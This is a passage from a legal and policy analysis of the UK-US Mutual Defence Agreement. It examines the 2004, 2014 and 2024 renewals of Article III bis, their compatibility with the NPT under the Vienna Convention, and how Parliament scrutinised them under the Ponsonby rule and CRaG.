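The ten-year renewals applied only to Article III bis, the one part of the MDA with an expiry date. When a peer asked in January 1995 how often the governments had renewed the MDA, the Foreign Office minister Baroness Chalker replied that it "is open-ended and does not require renewal", according to Hansard (1995). Under Article XII of the UK and US governments' *Agreement for Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (2014), the MDA stays in force until both governments agree to end it, except that either can end the exchange of information under Article II by giving a year's notice. Paragraphs A to D of Article III bis allowed transfers of parts and materials "prior to December 31, 2024", a limit that earlier versions had set at 2014, 2004 and 1994. The governments removed the date in 2024, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom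 amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

Officials helped to spread the mistake. In February 2004, another Foreign Office minister told peers to expect amendments to the MDA "including its renewal for a further 10 years" (Hansard, 2004). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *House Passes Legislation to Extend U.S-U.K. Nuclear Security Cooperation* made the same error about the whole agreement in 2014. Critics made it too. Chamberlain and colleagues warned in a footnote that the MDA would "fall" at the end of 2004 unless the governments renewed it.

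Renewals were not always ten years apart. The minister David Davis gave Parliament a list of amendments, printed in Hansard (1995), in which those since 1965 took effect in 1969, 1970, 1975, 1980, 1984 and 1994. Davis said the prime purpose of each was to extend Article III bis.

The table shows what would have happened if the governments had let the article lapse at the end of 2004 or 2014.

| Activity | MDA article | After a lapse |
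|---|---|---|
| Supplying Britain with non-nuclear components and other secret weapon-system parts | III bis A | Stops |
| Supplying Britain with nuclear material for weapons | III bis A | Stops |
| Supplying Britain with material for military reactors, enriched uranium and enrichment services | III bis B and C | Stops |
| Supplying the United States with British material and equipment | III bis D | Stops |
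| Exchanging information, including information to improve weapon design | II | Continues |
| Selling Britain a submarine reactor plant | III | Continues on paper, but for one plant only |
| Protecting, accounting for and limiting the use of items already supplied | III bis E, V and VI | Continues |

A lapse would have ended deliveries but left the two countries' weapon scientists free to exchange designs. This is awkward for the critics, because the design exchanges are among the plainest examples of one country helping the other improve its weapons. The effects would also have been gradual. Chamberlain and colleagues quote a 2002 ministerial answer that Britain had enough tritium for Trident "for the foreseeable future".

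In 2004 the British government told Parliament that the United States could not share nuclear technology or transfer materials without the 1958 agreement. That was a fair description of the agreement, but it blurred the distinction between the agreement as a whole and the one article that was about to expire.

### Whether a renewal is a new treaty

Singh and Chinkin argued in 2004 that each renewal is a new treaty, which the two governments must reconcile with the NPT. Their advice, published by the Acronym Institute, starts from a House of Commons researcher's remark that the 1994 amendment "was a treaty itself". The researcher was explaining how Parliament handles such documents, but Singh and Chinkin drew a conclusion about international law from the remark, connecting the two only with the word "accordingly". The inference is weak because a parliament may treat a document as a treaty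 whatever its status in international law.

Their conclusion is right, but there is a better reason for it than the one they give. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. The 2004 amendment was a signed agreement with its own articles and conditions for entering into force. The MDA contained no procedure for extending Article III bis, so transfers under the MDA could continue past the deadline only if both governments consented again. The NPT did have a procedure for its own extension, and Singh and Chinkin therefore regard the parties' 1995 decision to extend it indefinitely as a continuation of the same treaty.

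The published 2004 amendment only extended Article III bis, so testing it against the NPT means testing the effect of allowing transfers of parts and materials for ten more years. The scientists' visits, the working groups and the shared work on computer models took place mainly under Article II, which was not up for renewal. This narrower scope weakens Singh and Chinkin's case less than one might expect, because the phrases they quoted about Britain's operational readiness and its capability to design weapons both appear in Article III bis.

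Singh and Chinkin's reasoning also applies to renewals long before 2004. The NPT entered into force on 5 March 1970, and an amendment extending Article III bis of the Mutual Defence Agreement took effect on 8 April. Seven of the nine amendments up to 2014 took effect after the NPT did. If renewing the transfers breaches the NPT, Britain and the United States have been in breach almost since it began. Other governments did not treat the early renewals that way. One took effect in January 1975, and later that year the first Review Conference declared that all parties had faithfully observed Articles I and II. The declaration did not cover Article VI, on which Singh and Chinkin mainly relied.

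### Whether the older treaty has priority

Three articles of the Vienna Convention bear on a clash between the MDA and the NPT. Strictly, the Convention governs neither treaty, because it entered into force in 1980 and is not retroactive. Singh and Chinkin thought that it did apply to later renewals, but the United States has never joined the Convention and is bound only by those of its rules that are also customary law. The International Court of Justice has accepted the rules on interpretation and material breach as customary law. Singh and Chinkin knew of no such ruling on successive treaties, though the United States accepts that the Convention restates much existing law.

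Article 30 deals with successive treaties on the same subject. If all the parties to the earlier treaty have joined the later one, the earlier treaty applies only as far as it is compatible with the later. Both parties to the MDA joined the NPT, so the NPT would prevail over the 1958 text wherever the two conflicted. This weakens any argument that relies on the MDA's age.

A renewal reverses the order, because it is later than the NPT. Two states can usually change what they owe each other by making a new agreement, but not what they owe other states. Under a further paragraph of Article 30, which Singh and Chinkin do not quote, relations between two states follow the treaty that both have joined. The NPT therefore still governs relations between Britain and Mexico, for example, however often Britain renews its arrangements with Washington.

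Article 30 applies only if the treaties concern the same subject, which Singh and Chinkin found unclear. They cited a commentary on the Convention by Ian Sinclair, who wanted this requirement read strictly, to exclude a general treaty that touches only indirectly on an earlier one. They thought one could still argue that the subject was essentially the same. The overlap is plain for Article I of the NPT, which is about nuclear transfers, but doubtful for Article VI, which is about negotiations. But the MDA appears to satisfy Article I, so Article 30 applies most clearly where there appears to be no conflict to resolve.

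There may be no strict conflict under Article VI either. The MDA provides for transfers in quantities and at times "as may be agreed", so the two governments could keep the agreement and send nothing. It also does not stop them from negotiating on disarmament. Rebecca Johnson (2004), in *Renewal of US-UK Nuclear Cooperation 'in Breach of NPT' say Eminent Lawyers*, reported that Singh and Chinkin had advised that the NPT takes precedence over the MDA. Their advice was more tentative, and they called the rules on successive treaties "complex and difficult to apply".

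Article 41 covers agreements by which some parties to a multilateral treaty modify it between themselves. If the treaty does not provide for such an agreement, the agreement is lawful only if it meets three conditions: the treaty does not prohibit it, it does not affect the other parties' rights or obligations, and it does not depart from a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. All three are required, although Singh and Chinkin's summary puts "or" between the last two.

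Neither government presented the renewals as modifying the NPT, and it is hard to see what they would have modified. An agreement would depart from Article I if it sent Britain finished warheads, or from Article VI if it released the two countries from disarmament talks. The MDA rules out the first and contains nothing like the second. Article 41 is most useful for showing that, if the transfers did breach the NPT, Britain and the United States could not defend them by saying that they had agreed on different rules between themselves.

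Article 60 sets out what other states may do about a material breach, which means repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Britain has not repudiated the NPT, and in February 2004 the foreign secretary called it the cornerstone of the global system for non-proliferation and disarmament. Singh and Chinkin considered Articles I and VI both essential, so violating either would be a material breach. They did not say outright that the renewal was one, though they later said so about replacing Trident.

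Under this remedy, the other parties could agree unanimously to suspend or end the NPT, either for everyone or only between themselves and the state in breach. If the complaint were against Britain alone, the United States would have to agree. Suspending or ending the treaty would also release Britain from the duties that the complainants wanted it to perform, and Singh and Chinkin accepted that the aim was compliance, not termination. They found a more useful remedy in the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which also cover lesser breaches. Under the articles, a state must stop its breach and, where circumstances require, promise not to repeat it. For the MDA, that could mean halting the transfers.

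Under the same articles, an act is a breach if it does not conform to a state's obligations, so a shipment in 2004 had to conform to the NPT even if an agreement from 1958 authorised it. This answers most of the argument based on the agreement's age. The age still matters as evidence, because the NPT's negotiators knew of the American help and left it outside the ban on assistance, which supports the usual reading of Article I. It gives Britain little defence under Article VI, because governments could tolerate the help in 1968 and still expect both countries to negotiate in good faith.

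### The 2004 renewal

The amendment signed in Washington on 14 June 2004 replaced "2004" with "2014" throughout Article III bis (Acronym Institute, *Amendment to the 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement*, 2004). Its only other article dealt with entry into force.

Bush (2004) told Congress on the same day that the amendment also revised text, "principally in the Security Annex", to match current practice on personnel and physical security. The paper that the British government gave Parliament left out those revisions, so MPs could read only the one-line change.

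Parliament considered the amendment under the Ponsonby rule, a convention named after Arthur Ponsonby, a junior Foreign Office minister in the 1924 Labour government. Under the rule, the government laid a signed treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. This gave members time to object, but Singh and Chinkin confirmed that the rule was not legally binding and that ministers could ratify a treaty without Parliament's consent.

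In 2000 the government promised that it would normally provide a debate on a treaty with major political, military or diplomatic implications if the relevant select committee and the Liaison Committee, made up of select committee chairs, both asked for one. This was the one recognised way to get a debate, and an individual MP could not use it. BASIC therefore wrote to the chairs of the defence and foreign affairs committees months before the signing. The clerk of the defence committee replied that the committee would probably wish to examine the proposals. The foreign affairs chair left the matter to the defence committee.

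The campaign grew out of the previous renewal. According to BASIC's report, by Chamberlain and colleagues, the Conservative government of 1994 had tried to avoid any debate. Labour backbenchers eventually forced one by attaching it to a spending bill, and it ran from 1.56 to 3.15 in the morning on 15 December. Alan Simpson, the MP who opened that debate, worked with BASIC from 2003 to get information about the next renewal through written questions.

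Labour ministers were no keener on a debate than the Conservatives had been. In March 2004 Peter Hain, who managed the government's business in the Commons, told Simpson that the issues "fully merit the scrutiny to which you refer". But Hain would not provide government time for a debate, because the agreement was long-standing and its renewal required no change to British law. Both reasons concern the renewal's form, not whether ten more years of nuclear transfers were important enough to discuss.

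BASIC also disputed the government's claim that the amendment had no direct financial implications. Treaties that do have them need Parliament's assent. BASIC said that the two offices handling the exchanges in London and Washington cost about £470,000 a year to run, and that shipments of nuclear material must cost something too. Article III bis of the MDA gives this argument some support, because it makes the recipient responsible for packaging and transport costs. But the amendment did not oblige Britain to buy or receive anything, so the government's position was defensible, even if the phrase "no financial implications" was somewhat overstated.

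The government laid the amendment before Parliament on 21 June. The next day Lord Archer asked in the Lords whether other countries might see Britain's position as "at best, schizophrenic", given its promise to negotiate on disarmament. The defence minister Lord Bach replied that movements under the MDA did not involve nuclear weapons or explosive devices and "hence they do not contravene the treaty" (Hansard, 2004). This answered an objection under Article I, but Archer had asked about Article VI. Bach then listed the weapons Britain had given up since 1992, which was closer to the question.

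Two days later the Labour MP Llew Smith put down a motion calling for a debate in government time before ratification. Fifty-one MPs eventually signed the motion, which appears in the UK Parliament's *Us-Uk Mutual Defense Agreement Renewal And The Npt* (2004). It based its case on Article I, which was the weaker ground. It also quoted a comment from a committee of the 1995 Review Conference that differing interpretations "may have resulted in transfer of nuclear weapons". The comment came from a draft report that the conference never adopted, so it was not an official finding.

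The stronger argument, under Article VI, came too late to be of much use. Singh and Chinkin signed their advice on 20 July, and the campaigners released it on 26 July, four days after Parliament had risen for the summer. By then, most of the 21 sitting days had passed. Johnson reported that Miguel Marin Bosch, who had led Mexico's delegation at the 1995 conference, also called for a full public debate before Britain decided.

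The debate never took place. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) recorded that the amendment had entered into force on 9 December, three weeks before the deadline. The Acronym Institute's *Legality of any decision to replace Trident* (2006) complained that the government had "rushed" the renewal through using an "arcane parliamentary device". This is only partly fair, because the amendment was before Parliament for nearly six months, including the summer recess, and the Ponsonby rule was the ordinary procedure for treaties. The main weakness was that this procedure let ministers refuse a debate and ratify anyway.

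### The 2014 renewal

The next amendment, signed on 22 July 2014, changed much more than the expiry date. The full text is in the UK Foreign Office's *Amendment to the Agreement for Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (2015).

| Part of the MDA | What changed in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Preamble | New paragraph stating that the spread of atomic weapons technology, including to "sub-State actors", endangers both countries |
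| Article III | Britain may buy submarine reactor plants and parts in general, not one plant; the time limit on fuel sales goes; market prices replace official US charges |
| Article III bis | "2024" replaces "2014" |
| Article V | Permitted uses of what is exchanged expressly include assessing potential enemies' capabilities |
| Article IX | Patent terms extend to any reactor plant supplied |
| Article XI | The definition of classified information covers British markings equivalent to "Restricted" |

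The change to Article III is the most important, and it made the 2014 amendment more than a ten-year renewal. The original article covered a single submarine reactor plant and limited sales of enriched uranium for it to the ten years after August 1958. The 2014 text removed both limits, so the United States could now sell Britain reactor plants and their fuel indefinitely, even if Article III bis later lapsed.

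A reactor is not an explosive device, so the change raised no new problem under Article I. It is more relevant to Article VI, because Britain was planning a new class of missile submarine. According to Hansard, David Lidington denied any upgrade to Trident and said in the same speech that Britain was already ordering some items for the new submarines, ahead of the main decision in 2016, and that some of these transfers would take place under the MDA. Both statements could be true, since a replacement submarine need not carry a more capable weapon. But the amendment made it easier for Britain to stay nuclear-armed for another generation.

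The new preamble paragraph was an odd addition to an agreement for sharing weapons technology. One MP cited it in the debate as a reason to doubt that the MDA was compatible with the NPT. But it creates no obligation, and the two governments were clearly thinking of proliferation by others.

As in 2004, part of the renewal was secret. In his *Message to the Congress Transmitting an Amendment*, Obama (2014) said that the classified portions were going to Congress separately and that the changes to the annexes covered nuclear threat reduction, naval propulsion and personnel security. When an MP asked for the annexes, the Foreign Office refused in a parliamentary answer, saying that the UK Parliament had accepted their secrecy in 2004. Neither House had voted on the secrecy. In June 2004 Lord Astor, an opposition peer, had asked whether the confidential contents should stay undisclosed, and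 Lord Bach had agreed that they should.

Obama also misdescribed the extension when he told Congress that the amendment prolonged the provisions for exchanging classified information on defence plans, training and reactor design. Article II covers those subjects, and on the published text it had no expiry date. Bush had correctly described the 2004 extension as covering parts, materials and related technology. Obama otherwise followed Bush closely, but added that Britain intended to keep viable nuclear forces "into the foreseeable future", a statement slightly more useful than Bush's to a critic relying on Article VI.

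### The first test of CRaG

The 2014 amendment was the first change to the MDA laid before Parliament under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 (CRaG), which turned the Ponsonby rule into law and gave it some force. The government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which either House can resolve that ministers should not ratify it. CND's *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* describes the next steps.

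1. If only the Lords object, the government can ratify after publishing a statement of its reasons.

2. If the Commons object, the government's statement starts another 21 sitting days, during which the Commons can object again.

3. The Commons can repeat this as often as they like, and so could in theory block a treaty for good.

This is a real veto for the Commons, but MPs need an opportunity to use it, and the Act does not require the government to hold a debate or a vote, as a 2018 CND briefing points out. Parliament also cannot amend a treaty, so MPs could not, for example, have accepted the extension of Article III bis while rejecting the wider sales of reactors.

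In June 2014, before the signing, the Labour MP Jeremy Corbyn asked for a debate in government time. The government laid the amendment before Parliament on 16 October, and on 3 November the Green MP Caroline Lucas put down a motion that it "should not be ratified". The motion's wording, in the UK Parliament's *Us-Uk Mutual Defence Agreement* (2014), matched what CRaG requires, so the amendment could not have gone ahead as planned if the Commons had passed the motion. But it was an early day motion, which MPs use mainly to collect signatures and which is rarely debated. It collected 57 signatures, one of them three months after the amendment had entered into force.

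The debate on 6 November took place in time allotted to backbenchers, and only because Corbyn and Julian Lewis, a Conservative who strongly supported nuclear weapons, had applied for it. It was an adjournment debate, so MPs could not vote on the subject. Lewis said he and Corbyn had struggled to find people to take part.

Lewis argued that opponents of Trident were turning to the NPT and the MDA because they could not win votes or elections on the weapons themselves. There was some truth in this, and it suggests that the Commons would have approved the renewal comfortably if it had held a vote. But it does not answer the legal question, because an argument about a treaty is no weaker when the person making it has another goal.

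Corbyn contrasted Parliament's weakness with Congress, which he said had to debate and approve the renewal and had already debated it. The contrast was fair, but the details were wrong. A State Department spokesperson told NS&D Monitor that October that, under the ordinary procedure, the amendment could take effect after a review of 60 days of congressional session. The House of Representatives took up a bill to approve it only on 19 November, according to the Congressional Record's *Atomic Energy Cooperation Agreement Amendment* (2014), and used a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial business. ProPublica's timeline (2014) shows that the Senate passed the bill unchanged on 3 December and Obama signed it on 16 December. The bill let the amendment take effect as if it had met the usual statutory requirements, probably because the review period might otherwise have run past the end of the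 year. The amendment entered into force on 17 December.

Outside Parliament, James McKeon's *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement* (2014), published by the Stimson Center, an American research institute, had called on both governments to publish legal opinions on whether the MDA complied with the NPT. At the end of the debate Corbyn asked Lidington for a "lengthy, detailed and legally binding letter" on the same question. A detailed letter would have been useful, though no minister's letter could have been legally binding. Lidington had given three reasons why the transfers complied with Article I and a list of disarmament efforts under Article VI, but the only letter he promised was about experiments with plutonium.

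### How the two renewals compare

| | 2004 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Published changes | Expiry date only | Expiry date, reactor sales, preamble and smaller changes |
| Unpublished changes | Security annex | Annexes on threat reduction, naval propulsion and personnel security |
| From signing to laying before Parliament | 7 days | 86 days |
| From laying to entry into force | 171 days | 62 days |
| Parliament's power | None in law | The Commons could block ratification |
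| Debate on the renewal | None in government time | One backbench debate, without a vote |
| MPs' main motion | For a debate; 51 signatures | Against ratification; 57 signatures |

Parliament had more power over the renewal in 2014 than in 2004, but less time to use it. Congress received the 2014 amendment two days after the signing, while Parliament received it after twelve weeks, partly because of its summer recess. The Acronym Institute's complaint that the 2004 renewal was rushed would have fitted the 2014 renewal better.

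The weaker scrutiny of 2004 also did less damage, because ministers asked for little more than ten more years of an existing arrangement. In 2014 they also asked for a lasting extension of reactor sales, but the one debate MPs managed to hold barely covered the annual cost, likely quantities or legal basis of those sales. Much of it was about whether Britain should have nuclear weapons at all and which party could be trusted to keep them.

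## Judging the 2024 amendment that removed the expiry date

The amendment of July 2024 made the MDA's provisions on weapon parts and nuclear material indefinite. It changed little about what the NPT allows either government to do. It mainly reduced parliamentary scrutiny, because the old expiry date had forced ministers to bring part of the agreement back to Parliament, recently every ten years. Ministers ratified the amendment without firmly promising a replacement for that scrutiny.

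### What the text changed

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024) makes its most important change by removing the words "prior to December 31, 2024" throughout Article III bis. The provisions for supplying parts and material now continue until both governments agree to end them.

| Part of the MDA | What changed in 2024 |
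|---|---|
| Article II | New list of the kinds of information covered, including some that is not classified |
| Article III | Either government may sell naval reactor plants, parts and fuel to the other; "naval" replaces "submarine" |
| Article III bis | No expiry date |
| Article IV | The recipient gives up all claims against the supplier except contract claims |
| Article VIII | The governments may update security terms by written agreement, without amending the treaty |
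| Article XII | Protections for shared items survive termination; the governments settle disagreements only by consulting each other |

Officials gave different accounts of the change to Article II. President Biden told Congress, in the White House's *Amendment to the Agreement between the United States of America* (2024), that the amendment "clarifies" which information the two countries may exchange. In its memorandum to Parliament, the UK Government mentioned only updated terminology and classification language. In the Lords, the defence minister Lord Coaker said that the amendment would "broaden the types of information exchanged", and later in the same speech called the change a clarification.

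The amendment broadened the wording of the article. It added a newly defined category, "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but which a government still restricts. The paragraph on weapon design now expressly covers the properties of special nuclear material and the technology for producing or processing it. British and American scientists may already have been sharing all of this, in which case the new text only describes existing practice, but outsiders cannot tell. Either way, the change makes no difference under Article I of the NPT.

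The naval changes raise no new problem under Article I either. Joe Pitt-Rashid, the defence official who gave evidence to the Lords committee, called them "future-proofing". He said the text now refers to naval vessels in general because some American facilities also serve vessels other than submarines. Lord Etherton asked why a government could sell reactor equipment to "persons designated by the recipient Party", and whether involving third parties raised security issues. Pitt-Rashid did not know and offered to reply in writing.

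The amendment somewhat improved Britain's position on liability. According to the government's memorandum, Britain previously had to indemnify the United States for any damage or injury that a propulsion plant or its parts caused after leaving American territory. The amendment replaced this indemnity with the waiver of claims, which applies to whichever country receives the item.

Neither government can terminate the whole MDA alone, although the UK Defence Journal's *Britain proposes removing expiry date from UK-US nuke pact* describes the new terms as protecting shared information and equipment if "either party" terminates the agreement. Either government can still withdraw from sharing information on a year's notice, but it can no longer end Article III bis by declining to renew it.

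The amendment made the permission permanent but guaranteed no supplies, so the United States can still decline to send anything. Lord Boateng asked at the hearing what would happen if an American president objected to subsidising Britain's nuclear forces. Pitt-Rashid replied that the amendment itself would not raise British spending and that anything else would be a matter for future negotiation. A president who wanted better terms would have many opportunities to seek them.

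### From signature to entry into force

The dates come mainly from the UK Parliament's *Amendment, done at Washington on 25 July 2024, to the Agreement* (2024), a record of the treaty's progress through both Houses. A minister later confirmed the date of entry into force in a written answer (Pollard (2025), in *USA*).

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The two governments sign the amendment in Washington |
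| 26 July | The British government lays it before Parliament |
| 29 July | Biden sends it to Congress |
| 8 October | The Lords International Agreements Committee questions officials |
| 17 October | The committee publishes its report |
| 23 October | The Lords debate the amendment; Parliament's 21 sitting days end |
| 14 November | The amendment enters into force |
| 31 December | Article III bis would have lapsed |

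The 21 sitting days took 89 calendar days to pass because Parliament was in recess for most of that time. But Lord Hannay, a committee member, said the summer and party conference recesses had left no time to organise evidence sessions before members drafted their report. The committee held one session with officials and heard from no ministers or outside witnesses.

Lord Goldsmith, the committee's chair, contrasted this with the American procedure. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript of the debate, he said that Congress had two review periods totalling 90 days of continuous session. The first 30 days were for consulting the relevant committees, and in the other 60 Congress could pass a joint resolution of disapproval.

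The MDA may have received less than 90 days of session. Goldsmith reported on 23 October, 86 days after Biden's letter, that the congressional review was over, so the full 90 days cannot have followed the letter. The consultation may have started earlier, or Congress may have had only the 60 days that the State Department had described for the 2014 amendment. His broader point holds on either figure, because Congress had far more time than Parliament. But under both procedures, a treaty goes ahead if the legislature does nothing.

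The Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* reports that a group of senators from both parties and one independent proposed extending the agreement as part of the annual defence bill. The four were Tim Kaine, Deb Fischer, Tom Cotton and Angus King.

Only the Commons could have blocked ratification under CRaG, and Parliament's record lists no Commons debate on the amendment. The Lords debated it on the last day for objections, on a motion that only took note of the treaty. This was still more scrutiny than the Lords had given earlier renewals. Goldsmith's claim that Parliament had not debated the amendments of 1994, 2004 and 2014 was too broad, because backbenchers had secured Commons debates on those of 1994 and 2014.

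### The hearing of 8 October

Lord German asked Pitt-Rashid how Britain reconciled the MDA with the NPT. Pitt-Rashid gave the government's usual answer, citing the MDA's age, its exclusion of nuclear weapons and Britain's commitment to disarmament talks. German then asked what Britain had done in the past ten years. According to the International Agreements Committee transcript, Pitt-Rashid said that the Foreign Office was mainly responsible, described worsening trends in Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, and offered to write with details of actions "to support non-proliferation".

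Even a long list of those actions might not have answered the complaint under Article VI, which concerns disarmament negotiations. German was partly to blame, because he had asked about discussions on "nuclear proliferation". But a senior official defending Britain's good faith did not have an example of a disarmament negotiation ready.

The sharpest exchange was about Parliament. Pitt-Rashid had described many of the changes as "housekeeping" and expected Congress to see them the same way. Boateng asked whether he would use that word for a reduction in the Lords' ability to scrutinise the agreement. Pitt-Rashid first denied any reduction, then accepted that the amendment "removes a procedural opportunity", and finally said that "in light of this conversation I would no longer describe it as housekeeping".

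The members also asked what the government gained by removing the date. Lord Fox called the removal a backward step because each renewal had given the two countries a ready-made chance to update the agreement. Pitt-Rashid replied that they could still review it whenever they wished, that no nuclear programme required a review at a fixed date, and that the change brought Article III bis into line with the rest of the treaty. Lord Anderson then asked whether keeping the date would do any harm. Pitt-Rashid called it "a peculiarity that is avoidable", but conceded when pressed that it was "not a great disadvantage". He added that he did not expect the United States to react well if Britain reopened the point.

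This concession matters, but it was about administrative inconvenience and was not an admission that the change was pointless. It is also hard to reconcile with Coaker's statement two weeks later that both countries had regarded removing the expiry date as a priority.

A fixed deadline can cut off supplies because a legislature is busy or an administration is changing. This was a better argument for the amendment than tidiness, but the government's witnesses hardly used it. In 2014 the renewal took effect only two weeks before the deadline, after Congress had passed a special bill. In 2024 the deadline fell less than three weeks before a new American administration took office, and Hannay asked for reassurance that Washington would finish in time. Submarines and warheads take decades to build and run, so the risk of an accidental lapse was a good reason to change the old arrangement. It was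 a weaker reason to abolish the date, since the governments could have started earlier or set a longer period.

### A report every ten years

The International Agreements Committee complained that Parliament would lose its regular review of the agreement, though it did not object to making Article III bis indefinite. In *Scrutiny of International Agreements* (2024), published six days before the debate, it asked the government to report to Parliament every ten years on the progress and operation of the MDA.

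Hannay had already asked at the hearing whether such a promise would conflict with Britain's obligations to the United States, and Pitt-Rashid said he did not believe it would. In the debate, Hannay remarked that "10 years is a long way off, but infinity is a bit longer" and asked for an unequivocal commitment.

Peers disagreed about how much a commitment would be worth. Anderson said a minister's assurance was fundamentally different from a statutory obligation. Baroness Smith, a Liberal Democrat, trusted Coaker to keep such a promise but pointed out that a government ten years later might be less open. Lord Howell was less worried, because members could put down motions and hold their own debate every ten years. Members could do this, but a peer's motion would not oblige the government to disclose anything or give the Commons a treaty to reject.

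Coaker's answer fell short of what Hannay had asked for. He said the government was, in principle, "content to explore how we can satisfy the intent of the committee", and promised a formal response. Goldsmith described this as an in-principle commitment and said the committee would hold the government to it. But Coaker had committed only to exploring how to satisfy the committee's intent, which left room for something other than a report every ten years.

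The government ratified the amendment before formally responding to the International Agreements Committee. Its response, listed as the committee's *Government response Scrutiny of International Agreements* (2025), arrived on 17 December 2024, when the amendment had been in force for a month. The committee's chair wrote to the defence secretary, John Healey, about the response on 8 January, and the letter was made public on 23 January as *Letter from the Chair to the Rt Hon John Healey MP* (2025). The catalogue entries for the two documents do not describe their contents, so they do not show whether the government accepted the ten-yearly report, offered an alternative or refused.

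The exchange seems to have ended there. The UK Parliament's committee file, *Amendment to UK-US Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024), lists one report, one government response and one letter. In October 2025, when an MP asked when the MDA had last been renewed, Pollard replied that the agreement was "now enduring in its entirety" and did not mention a regular report. If the government did agree to a regular report and counted from the amendment, the first would be due in 2034.

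### Future amendments

Ministers also said that Parliament would scrutinise any later change to the MDA. Pitt-Rashid told the committee that future amendments would come back to it, but Coaker's promise covered only amendments "that fall within the scope" of CRaG. According to the government's memorandum, the UK and US will decide how to bring each amendment into force, and the government will follow CRaG if the amendment requires ratification. The two countries could therefore choose a form of agreement that does not go before Parliament under the Act.

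Goldsmith made this complaint about treaties in general in March 2026. Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026) records him saying that amendments to a treaty might escape scrutiny even when the original had gone through CRaG, because scrutiny depended on the process the government chose. His committee had asked ministers to grant one extension of up to 21 days when it gave good reasons, unless they had compelling operational reasons to refuse. Ministers would not commit to this and saw no strong case for more fundamental reform. Lord Callanan, speaking for the Conservatives, agreed with ministers about fundamental reform but complained that, by refusing the Commons a debate on the treaty on the Diego Garcia military base, they had made the power to block ratification practically worthless.

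The 2024 amendment may reduce the need for later ones. Much of it updates old definitions and security markings, and the new Article VIII lets the governments make some such changes by written agreement. Article XII now also provides for "implementing instruments" to carry out the MDA's provisions. These cannot override the agreement, but they can contain details that Parliament might otherwise have seen in an amendment. No evidence suggests that the governments drafted either clause to avoid scrutiny. Both are common in long-lived treaties, but they matter more now that no expiry date brings the treaty back to Parliament.

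### Whether the expiry date was out of place

Lord Verdirame made the fullest case for removing the expiry date. He knew the legal dispute well from Britain's side, having represented it at the International Court of Justice in a case about its disarmament duties. He argued that the MDA as a whole was already indefinite. In practice, he said, ending such close nuclear cooperation would always require an agreement and a staged process, so an expiry date on one article "seemed rather out of place".

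He was right about the treaty as a whole, which refutes the most sweeping criticism. Governments had only ever had to renew Article III bis, and not always at ten-year intervals. London CND's *Mutual Defence Agreement becomes a permanent nuclear pact* wrongly says that governments had brought the MDA to Parliament for approval every ten years since 1958.

His argument is weaker on Article III bis itself. The article would have expired on 31 December 2024 if the governments had done nothing, so ending it did not require an agreement. A lapse would not have been chaotic either, because the MDA's rules on protecting and accounting for items already supplied would have stayed in force.

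It is also a weak objection to Article III bis that it had an expiry date when the clauses around it did not. The article covers the physical ingredients of nuclear weapons, and the two governments could sensibly have wanted to reconsider those more often than the rest. A permanent policy can have a recurring deadline, as Smith's comparison with the order that keeps the Armed Forces Act in force shows. She and Coaker had discussed that order the day before. Parliament has to renew its consent to the armed forces every year, and nobody takes this as a sign that Britain is about to disband them.

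Verdirame supported the call for a report every ten years, so he and the committee agreed on the main practical question. They differed from the critics mainly in thinking that the transfers were lawful and desirable.

### Whether permanence makes the Article VI problem worse

In a motion published by the UK Parliament, 27 MPs object that the amendment removes the "regular review and opportunity for amendment and expiry" and accuse both governments of violating Articles I and VI of the NPT.

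Removing the expiry date does not strengthen the complaint under Article I, because a lawful shipment of uranium does not become unlawful when the agreement covering it has no end date.

Removing the expiry date gives some support to the critics' case under Article VI, where they have to show a lack of good faith. In 2014 the two governments extended the transfers for ten years, and in 2024 they extended them indefinitely. Coaker said that there was "no operational or other requirement" for a renewal date. A critic could fairly reply that a duty to negotiate on nuclear disarmament is a reason to periodically review an agreement that supplies nuclear weapon programmes. Article VI does not require such reviews, but a government that was serious about disarmament might have wanted to keep them.

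The amendment adds little to the evidence of bad faith, however. The two countries can still end the MDA, and could do so if they ever negotiated their weapons away. As Coaker told the Lords, the agreement also does not commit Britain to possessing nuclear weapons indefinitely. Biden did tell Congress that Britain intended to keep viable nuclear forces into the foreseeable future, but Obama had said the same in 2014, when the expiry date was still in place. The date had never brought disarmament closer, since the governments extended it every time. The critics' best evidence of bad faith is still Britain's thin record of disarmament talks and its higher warhead limit, neither of which depends on how long Article III bis lasts.

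### The lost occasion for challenge

The amendment did not change Britain's or the United States' obligations under the NPT. By Singh and Chinkin's reasoning, it was itself a new treaty that the two governments had to reconcile with those obligations in 2024. But it removed the need for another new treaty by the end of 2034. Anyone who objects to the transfers then will have to challenge a continuing practice, most of it secret, rather than a newly signed agreement.

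Earlier deadlines had been useful because each put something on the public record that the government had not volunteered. The 2004 renewal prompted the Singh–Chinkin opinion, the 2014 renewal led to the debate in which a minister gave the government's fullest answer on Article I, and the 2024 amendment produced Pitt-Rashid's concessions. None of these came close to stopping a renewal.

David Cullen of the Nuclear Information Service thought the change was meant to reduce scrutiny. "The idea is to put this beyond democratic accountability in perpetuity", he said in Beyond Nuclear International's *Poodles and puppet masters* (2024). Neither the text nor the hearing shows that motive, and Pitt-Rashid denied any intention to reduce scrutiny. Hannay called the loss of scrutiny a damaging step backwards but was willing to suppose it was inadvertent. Cullen also overstated the effect, because Parliament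 can still hold debates and summon officials, and a future British government can stop asking for American parts and material.

But the Commons did lose a real power, though it had never used it. Under the old arrangement, a majority of MPs opposed to the transfers could have blocked the next extension if they had secured a vote, and Article III bis would then have lapsed without American consent. The same majority today would have to persuade the government to stop the transfers, and could remove the article only if the United States agreed. A ten-yearly report would give MPs information and a reason to hold a debate, but it would not restore that power.

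## Taking a complaint of breach to a forum

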